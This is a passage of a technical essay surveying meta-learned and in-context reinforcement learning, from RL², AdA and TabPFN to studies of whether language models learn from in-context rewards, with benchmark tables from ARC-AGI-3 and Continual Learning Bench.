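$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of training tasks, $n$ is the number of episodes the network gets on each task $M$, and $G_i$ is its return in episode $i$. The ceiling is the highest average that any learner could reach, including learners nobody has invented. It is lower than perfect play, because even the best learner starts each task without knowing what is hidden in it. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a trained network approximates this ideal learner if it is flexible enough and if the outer training finds the best weights. The ideal also depends on $p$, so a learner that is nearly perfect for one set of tasks can be poor at another.

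### RL² on slot machines

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on slot-machine problems, for which researchers had already designed very good algorithms. Each arm paid 1 with a hidden probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and paid 0 otherwise. The learner was a recurrent network that received its last action and reward at every step. TRPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, set its weights.

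TRPO updated the network's weights once every 250,000 steps, which is 500 complete problems of 500 pulls each. Within a problem, the trained network could change its choice of arm after a single pull.

The table shows the average total reward on 1,000 new problems. Thompson sampling is the posterior sampling described earlier, applied to the arms' reward rates. The Gittins index scores each arm by its likely reward and by how much a pull would reveal. It is the best possible method when the game never ends and later rewards count for steadily less.

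| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
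| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 or 100 pulls, RL² matched the best algorithms or did slightly better. It could beat the Gittins index because these games end after a fixed number of pulls, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index. With 500 pulls it fell behind, and with 500 pulls and 50 arms it achieved only 88% of the Gittins index's gain over random play.

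To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded play by the Gittins index. This network played as well as the index. So the network could play better, but without an algorithm to copy, TRPO had failed to find the weights for it.

RL² showed a similar pattern in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. It beat all the specialised algorithms when it had up to 50 episodes of ten steps, and lost to the best of them from 75 episodes on. After ten episodes a learner has taken 100 steps, or about two for each combination of state and action, too few to work out the rules of the world. In training, RL² had learned to settle early on whatever looked good.

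In a third test, the network had to use camera images to find a target in a maze. It trained on two episodes per maze. In the best run, its average successful route in new mazes fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. When Duan and colleagues let it continue for three more episodes, the routes lengthened slightly, to 43 or 44 steps. The network sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

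### A learning rule unlike the one that trained it

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed the same method. On bandit problems with two unrelated arms and 100 pulls, their network beat UCB and Thompson sampling but not the Gittins index. The results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would have done worse.

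They also ran experiments in which the arms' rewards were related. In one, there are 11 arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh never gives more than 1, but its exact reward reveals which arm gives 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average and a random guess among the others gives 1.4, so a learner that maximizes immediate reward will guess. Over all five pulls, guessing until the good arm turns up earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm once and then the good arm four times earns an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55.

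The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and the good arm every time after that. Thompson sampling never did this, even though the researchers gave it a correct description of how the problems were generated, because it pulls only arms that might be the best. The network learned the better strategy without anyone programming it or providing examples of it.

The inner rule can also differ in kind from the outer one. In another task, each of two actions usually leads to its own destination but sometimes to the other one. When an action leads to its less likely destination and the agent finds a reward there, a simple trial-and-error learner repeats that action, while an agent that understands the layout switches to the action that usually leads there. The network also switched, even though a simple trial-and-error algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues caution that this behaviour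 can be interpreted in other ways.

Networks that specialise in one kind of problem can do worse on others. Some networks were trained on pairs of arms whose payout rates always added up to 1, so each arm also gave information about the other. They did about as well as the Gittins index on such pairs, but did worse on unrelated arms than a network trained on those, because they relied on a link between the arms that no longer existed.

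Jiuqi Wang and colleagues asked why training on reward produces a learner, and in 2025 they proved part of an answer. They considered a simplified transformer that only predicts how much reward will follow each situation. One of the weight settings with the lowest possible training loss makes every layer carry out a step of temporal difference learning, a standard method that moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next situation. A network can therefore end up with a learning rule just because that rule predicts well. The proof doesn't cover choosing actions or guarantee that training will find these weights.

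### AdA

Tests on slot machines and small mazes don't show whether the method works on varied tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. The rules can be partly or completely hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and some combinations of objects make the goal unreachable. The agent earns a reward only while the goal is met.

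Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The team built a pool of 25 billion tasks and compared two ways of choosing from it. The first ran the agent on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agent's score and the score of an agent that did nothing met certain conditions. The second kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible, judging by its last attempt. Both worked much better than choosing at random, and the archive worked best, especially when the agent had many attempts. The tasks it selected became more complex as the agent improved.

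During training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. To compare inner and outer learning directly, the team measured its scores against a copy of AdA whose weights they had trained further on the test tasks. On one task where the wrong pair of objects vanishes, AdA came close to that copy's score after eight attempts.

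The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and people. Over the first few attempts, AdA improved at least as quickly as the people. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training world, so this failure looks like an example of premise 2.

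AdA did have something to copy at first. For the first 4 billion training steps (out of 100 billion for the main agent), it was also rewarded for matching a smaller teacher network that had itself learned from reward. The largest network did worse than a much smaller one when trained without a teacher, but clearly better when trained with one. A student the same size as its teacher also ended up well ahead of it after the same total amount of experience. So a learner that starts by copying another can surpass it if the outer training goes on to reward the learner directly.

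### Larger networks, longer memories and more tasks

AdA's scores rose steadily as its transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million weights. The gain was larger when the agent had more attempts, so size helped it learn from experience more than it helped on the first try. Size also helped most on the tasks where AdA was weakest. However, the largest network wasn't always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

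A longer memory helped in much the same way, even when the shorter one could already hold every step. Five attempts take at most 1,500 steps, but performance over them kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200. The team attributes this to the shorter memories reaching that far back only indirectly, through traces of old steps in more recent ones.

The number of training tasks still mattered far above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for regression. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks beat those trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network. The pools are less varied than one might expect from their size. The smaller one, for example, combined just 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games.

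The length of training tasks also limited learning. AdA, trained on up to six attempts per task, stopped improving after 13. When trained on up to 24 attempts, with its memory lengthened to match, it kept improving for more than 30 minutes. Lengthening the memory alone did not help, since the agent had never learned to use the extra memory.

Going beyond the training length can even make performance worse. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on networks trained for about 20 episodes per task to steer a simulated vehicle while keeping some cost within a budget. In a longer test with fixed weights, one network's return fell from 0.911 in episode 20 to 0.045 in episode 100, although its context never held more steps than in training. This supports the view that learning in context is short-lived, but AdA's results suggest that developers can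 extend it by training on longer tasks.

### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), one of the strongest successors to RL² and AdA, controls walking robots. Its network was trained in the same way, on 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The network doesn't receive a description of the body it is controlling, so it has to work out what the body is like from how it responds, using a memory that spans several attempts.

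They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score is the fraction of the distance to a goal that the robot covered.

| Controller | Average score on ten robots |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Network told the robot's measurements, with a short memory | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network trained like LocoFormer | 0.37 |
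| Separate expert trained on each robot | 0.99 |

Five seconds of practice helped TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, the most, raising its score from 0.87 to 0.96. A real robot that had to balance on legs without ankle motors fell on the network's first attempt but walked steadily by the third. When the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then learned to move forward with large swings from the thigh.

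LocoFormer nearly matched the experts. Training it took 500 times as much computation as training one expert, so it saves computation only if it replaces more than 500 of them. Liu and colleagues also had to design the robot generator by hand, and they expect that designing one for other skills would be difficult.

*METTA* (2026) extends the method to kinds of robot-arm manipulation absent from training. It gives a reward-trained learner a long memory and reports success rates on these tasks up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods. Language models can also improve through practice. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra practised 14 simulated chores and then scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for a robot controller trained on demonstrations.

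### TabPFN

The clearest case of an inner learner beating ordinary training involves no reward. Much of the data in medicine, business and science comes in tables, and a common task is to predict one column from the others, such as whether a patient has a disease. For about 20 years the best tools were boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. These methods are trained from scratch on each table, and users often spend hours tuning their settings.

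Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer called TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, *Nature*, 2025). To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, passes random noise through it, and records some of the resulting values as columns. It also adds common defects such as missing entries. The program then hides some of the answers, and the transformer learns to predict them from the rest of the table. Given a real table with the labelled rows in its context, TabPFN predicts the labels of the other rows in one pass, without any change to its weights.

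No learning algorithm produced the answers TabPFN trained on, so no algorithm's performance limits its own. An ideal network would mix predictions much as in the formula for algorithm distillation, but over every process that could have generated the table. As with a reward-trained learner, the ceiling depends on the training distribution. Even the ideal prediction could be bad if real tables come from processes that the program generating the training tables never produces.

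Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification problems, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest conventional methods did after four hours of tuning, about 5,000 times as long. The next table compares it with CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method. On each dataset, the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0, which makes the differences look larger than they are.

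| Problem | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, tuned | TabPFN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.752 | 0.939 | 0.822 | 0.952 |
| Regression | 0.872 | 0.923 | 0.875 | 0.968 |

CatBoost still did better than TabPFN on some datasets. TabPFN ran on a graphics card while the other methods used only ordinary processors, though Hollmann and colleagues found that the other methods did not benefit from a graphics card. The outer training took two weeks on eight graphics cards. If TabPFN saves four hours on each new table, it makes up for those two weeks after 84 tables.

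*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the September 2026 version, shows that the size limits have since grown a lot. Where the table gives two weight counts, the first is for classification and the second is for regression.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 (the *Nature* version) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 and 11 million |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 and 10 million |
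| 3 | 1 million | 2,000 | 53 and 58 million |
| 3.5 | 1 million | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark. The best conventional competitor there is a neural network trained separately on each table, and a TabPFN-3.5 variant that uses extra computation on each table beat it in 96% of comparisons. On a more varied benchmark, tuned conventional networks still lead on very large tables. They also lead when the test rows come from a later period or from a group absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital, but that lead disappears on tables with fewer than 100,000 rows.

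*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 did worse than XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on two sets of hospital records. TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759, while XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792. The paper also shows that using only 12 of TabPFN-3's 24 layers changes its score by no more than 0.003 on any of eight datasets. Boosting builds its trees one after another, yet a dozen layers can often do as well or better, so learning a table apparently doesn't require a long chain of steps. Learning a new field of mathematics, the kind of case Byrnes has in mind in his argument about serial steps, may well require one.

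### From tables to control

*ICR-RL* uses TabPFN as part of a reinforcement learner. Each recorded step becomes a row of a table, with the situation and the action as columns and an estimate of future reward as the label. The method then improves the labels in rounds. As in the value learning of Lin and colleagues, each new label is the reward that followed plus the value of the best next action. Here that value is discounted, and TabPFN predicts it from the previous round's table. With each round, a reward affects the labels one step further back. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from some random exploration, and adds its most successful episodes to the table.

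Over 250 episodes, this agent was competitive with DQN and beat PPO and TRPO on three classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, getting an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging up a jointed arm. DQN, PPO and TRPO all change their weights as they learn. The result is surprising because TabPFN was trained on tables with independent rows, whereas here each step of an episode depends on the last and the labels keep changing.

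The method has worked only on problems described by a few numbers, and the designers had to reshape the rewards to give the agent frequent feedback. When they made rewards rare in the pole task, TabPFN did much worse than TabICL, a similar network trained on different artificial tables. Much of the method's success also comes from the hand-written loop.

Inner learners can therefore beat general-purpose training on small problems that resemble the ones they trained on, because they start with good assumptions, which matter most when data are scarce. As data accumulate, a method that learns each problem from scratch depends less on its assumptions and can catch up, as the conventional algorithms did against RL² in the longer games. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with a small language model on two kinds of puzzle. Using skills collected in its context, the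 model solved 23.3% of one kind and 12% of the other, compared with 20% and 6% when its weights were trained on the same amount of experience. Weight training matched those results with 3.2 and 1.5 times as much experience, respectively.

This is enough to reject premise 3 as a general claim about inner learners. It is weaker evidence against premise 4, because the good assumptions came from outer training on millions of problems that developers chose or generated. But TabPFN has no information about a particular table until the labelled rows are in its context, so its developers can test how well it learns without knowing what it will learn from users' tables.

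## Whether language models learn from reward in their context

RL² and AdA learned from reward in context because their outer training rewarded them for doing so. Language models mostly train on predicting text and then on solving problems one at a time. Even so, agents built on them often do better on later attempts at a task than on the first. Researchers often call this in-context reinforcement learning, the ability Marks dismissed as a rounding error. One way to test whether the agents are learning from reward is to change the rewards in the context and see whether the improvement disappears.

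### Attempts with the wrong rewards

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this test by giving a language model the same problem repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and their rewards in the context. They used three problem sets. In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model writes a short program, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. In ScienceWorld, a text game, the model carries out school science tasks over many steps.

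The researchers compared true rewards with flipped rewards, random rewards and no rewards. Flipping turns a reward $r$ into $r_{\max} - r + r_{\min}$, so a program that passed 90% of its tests appears in the context with a score of 10%. As a baseline, the model also tried each problem with no earlier attempts in its context.

The main runs gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. With true rewards, the model clearly outperformed the version without memory, but it improved about as much with random rewards or none. Flipped rewards, which made the best attempts look like the worst, made it do slightly worse on the programming problems, but it still did much better than without memory. A learner that followed its rewards should have got worse instead of improving.

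These averages don't rule out a modest benefit from rewards. On HumanEval+, scores were 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0).

In these runs, changing the rewards could also change the model's next attempts, so the researchers gave the model the same five attempts every time and changed only the rewards beside them. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming set, for 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, attempts with true rewards did not help. In another 133 they helped, but random or flipped rewards helped at least as much. True rewards helped more than both alternatives in only 14 pairs, or 3.9%.

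That figure probably understates the effect of rewards. If rewards made no difference and scores varied at random without ties, true rewards would still come first in at least a third (about 49) of the 147 pairs that improved. The actual number was 14, so many scores must have been tied, and the researchers counted ties as evidence that the reward did not matter. But if a model passes every test under all conditions, its score can't show whether it used the reward. In the longer runs, where attempts accumulated, about half of the improvements on MBPP+ problems depended on true rewards.

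### Copying earlier attempts

The KAIST researchers also measured how often Qwen repeated a program from its context. With no attempts in the context, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. The share rose to 34.3% when the model could read those attempts without rewards, and was 30.5% when it also saw their true rewards. It was still about 27% when every attempt was marked as a complete failure, and about 30% when the model was told to try something different.

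The rewards raised the rate at which the model repeated the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0%, and lowered the rate for the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. But moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised its rate much more, to 13.2%.

Corrupting the attempts also made little difference. On MBPP, the model's average score was 0.245 with its real attempts in the context, 0.243 when the researchers shuffled the attempts' middle lines, and 0.242 when they inserted a random token that broke each program. With attempts at a different problem, the score fell to 0.122. The model apparently benefited from seeing roughly what an answer to the problem looks like, whether or not the answer worked. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models were doing ordinary in-context learning. Earlier research had found that such learning suffers little even when worked examples have random labels.

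This supports Marks's view for small and mid-sized models that learn from raw attempts. None of the models tested was very large. The open ones had 4 to 9 billion weights, and the others were smaller versions of commercial models. The instructions also asked the models for only a program or a single action, so the answers contained no discussion of what had gone wrong.

The model may favour the best attempt much more strongly when it writes something first. When Qwen wrote a short thought before its program, it repeated the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, a ratio of more than four to one. Without the thought, the ratio was 1.2 to one. The probabilities the model assigned to the stored attempts did not shift in the same way, so this is weak evidence. When the researchers replaced the raw attempts with the model's written reflections on them, the copying fell to about 12%,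 below the rate with no memory. In ScienceWorld, such reflections worked about as well as raw attempts with true rewards.

### Training across several attempts

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* trains models to use rewards, which the KAIST researchers did not do. It applies the idea behind RL² to Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Its method, ORBIT, rewards the model for the number of successes in three attempts at the same game, with all three attempts kept in its context.

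The models trained for 100 weight updates on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the models on two new games, Mastermind and a maze game in which the agent sees only the neighbouring squares. For comparison, they trained another model on the same five games with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each attempt separately. The table shows how often the model with 8 billion weights succeeded on its third attempt.

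| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary training improved results in the maze but worsened them in Mastermind, while ORBIT roughly doubled the success rate in both. Averaged over the two games, the ORBIT model with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

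Larger ORBIT models improved most on the third attempt and little on the first, where the largest sometimes did worse. This would be expected if they used the first attempt to explore. However, ordinary training had already produced most of the increase in exploration. After failing once, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new positions on its next attempt, compared with 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 after ORBIT. ORBIT's larger advantage may therefore be in how the model used what it found.

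The new games somewhat resemble the old ones. In both Mastermind and Wordle, the player works out a hidden sequence from structured clues, so success at one after training on the other is only mild evidence against premise 2. The comparison of model sizes also makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its third-attempt success on the test games.

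ORBIT's results also show learning from experience in general more than learning from reward. The agent finds out where the walls are in a maze and gets clues after each guess in Mastermind, so a model could improve a lot while ignoring whether it had won. Repeating the KAIST test on an ORBIT model, with false reports of success and failure, would show how much it learns from the reward itself.

### Rewriting the prompt

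A developer with a limited number of trials on a new task can use the results to update the model's weights or to write a better prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Its method, also called GEPA, starts with a simple prompt and runs the system on a few training examples. A language model then reads the full record of the run, including feedback such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set of examples and adds it to a pool of prompts.

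GEPA usually revises a prompt that is the best in the pool on at least one example, so a prompt that solves an unusual problem can survive even if its average score is poor. When GEPA instead always revised the prompt with the highest average score, it tended to get stuck, and its average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

One task requires two document searches. GEPA turned a one-line instruction for the second search into a page of advice, such as to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question.

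The other method used 24,000 trials for each task with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that ORBIT also uses. All scores in the table are for Qwen3 8B on test questions.

| Task | Original prompt and weights | GRPO | GEPA | Trials used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
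| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with between a third and a thirteenth as many trials. It used most of its trials only to compare prompts, and needed 79 to 737 per task to produce the lessons in those prompts. GRPO did better on AIME, perhaps because a page of advice can't convey much mathematical skill. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap is a difference of about two problems.

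The comparison favours GEPA because GRPO received only a score for each attempt, while GEPA also received written feedback on what had gone wrong. A score of 0 for a program that won't compile is much less useful than a message naming the faulty line. GRPO's 24,000 trials were also fairly few for reinforcement learning, since some projects use hundreds of thousands. The results are therefore strong evidence that language models can learn efficiently from written feedback, but weaker evidence that lessons are generally better stored in contexts than in weights.

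The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This is close to the test suggested earlier for an agent's notes, because GPT-4.1 Mini had no part in writing the prompts and answered questions that GEPA had not used. The prompts evidently contained general lessons, not just facts about the training examples.

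### Updating the weights for a single problem

On some very hard problems, updating the weights seems to help more than learning in context. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the one problem to be solved. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the weights. The 50 rounds cost about $500 per problem.

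Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but here only the best solution matters. The researchers therefore maximise

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\right]\right],$$

where $s$ is the solution the model starts from, $a$ an attempt to improve it, and $R$ the reward. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the training favours the best attempts. Suppose nine attempts earn 1 and one earns 3. With $\beta = 2$, the best attempt gets about 86% of the total weight, compared with 25% if the weights were proportional to reward.

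The next table compares this method with two that leave the weights fixed and also make 25,600 attempts. One starts from scratch each time and keeps the best result. The other, OpenEvolve, puts earlier solutions and information about them into the prompt.

| Problem | Best human result | Independent attempts | OpenEvolve | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
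| Running time of a program for graphics chips, in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | Not reported | 1,161 |
| Contest in designing fishing nets (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | Not reported | 567,062 |
| Contest in planning production, in millions of points | 847.7 | 772.4 | Not reported | 848.4 |
| Removing noise from measurements of cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Updating the weights gave the best result on every problem in the table, though it barely beat OpenEvolve on the cell measurements. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its long prompts often filled the 32,768-token context before the model finished its answer.

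To find out what made the difference, the researchers removed parts of their method on the graphics chip problem.

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no earlier solutions in the prompt | 5,352 |
| Updated weights, no earlier solutions in the prompt | 5,274 |
| Fixed weights, earlier solutions in the prompt | 2,061 |
| Updated weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, earlier solutions in the prompt | 1,986 |
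| Full method | 1,203 |

Putting earlier solutions in the prompt made the program 2.6 times as fast without any weight updates. Updating the weights without those solutions made it only 1.5% faster. With both, it was 4.4 times as fast. So the context contributed more than the weight updates did, and the updates were useful mainly when combined with the earlier solutions. These results come from single runs on one problem, so the exact proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

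*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) instead updates only a small model that suggests what to change, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the complete solutions. The larger model benefits from the training through the text in its context. In a system like this, it is hard to say whether the learning happens in the weights or in the context.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is closer to Marks's question of how well a model can learn an unfamiliar task while in use. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of games, made by human designers, that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses from a few actions, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

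The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and 100% means matching that standard on every level of every game. An ordinary person would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that its average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored under 1% on its benchmark in March 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% that month.

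These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard setup, which limits what a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still read its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

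ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more complete comparison, using games that are not fully public. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning and summarises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

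Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted setup. With the same weights throughout, a better memory of its own experience and reasoning added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. This is strong evidence that what a model works out and keeps in its context can account for much of what it can do.

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It developed a shorthand in its notes for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its plans. ARC Prize had expected that people would still learn from fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games. But the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, so the results don't show whether a model could learn as efficiently from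 noisy or open-ended experience.

A better procedure for using experience can also raise the score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against all their observations, and plan with it. With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup. Some of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort and keeping the better result. People designed the procedure, so the model did not discover the whole method of learning in its context.

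### How much of the rise comes from training

The standard setup did not include the changes OpenAI had proposed, so the rise from under 1% to 79% came from new models and, in that sense, from outer training. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's abilities in general to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, but its launch announcement does not say how much each contributed to this score. Anthropic has not explained the jump in Claude Opus 5's score, but The Decoder considers specially prepared data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

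However, training might raise the score by making a model better at exploring, forming hypotheses and remembering what happened, which would help with many unfamiliar tasks. It might also teach the model about typical puzzle games, leaving it less to learn in each new one. Developers could have trained their models on the 25 public games or produced thousands of similar ones to train on, much as DeepMind did for AdA. The models would still have to learn each hidden game in context, but their ability might not extend far beyond games of this kind.

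ARC-AGI-3 scores can't separate these explanations. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize uses a standard setup, without special settings for each company, to compare models fairly. ARC Prize now also publishes scores from a setup with better memory. Comparing the two shows how much a model gains from better memory, but not how well it would do with none, because the standard setup also lets it keep notes. To measure learning, researchers need to compare a model that keeps its experience with the same model starting afresh each time.

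### Separating starting ability from improvement

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Each task is a series of problems that share something a model can learn. In one, the model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it did not need. A model that remembers how the database works can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so the model also has to detect that some of what it learned is out of date.

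The other tasks involve software, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasts and poker. For every task, the researchers run the model once with its memory intact and once with the memory cleared before each problem. They report the improvement as a share of what was possible:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. If a model scores 0.40 when it starts afresh, 0.55 with its memory and could at most score 1, its gain is 0.15 out of 0.60, or 25%. The numerator is the quantity $\Delta$ from the discussion of premise 4.

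The next table shows some of the results. Overall reward is also a percentage, where 0% is GPT-5.4's score when it started afresh on every problem and 100% is the maximum.

| Model and memory | Overall reward | Gain from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 22.3% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes | 3.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4, automatic retrieval of memories (Mem0) | 15.1% | 20.2% |
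| GPT-5.4, notes | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 8.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | −5.6% | 6.2% |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Keeping the full history usually worked at least as well as more elaborate kinds of memory, although these series contained only tens of problems and longer ones might favour summaries. The systems also rank differently by overall reward than by gain from experience. When both used notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower overall reward than GPT-5.4 but gained more than twice as much from experience.

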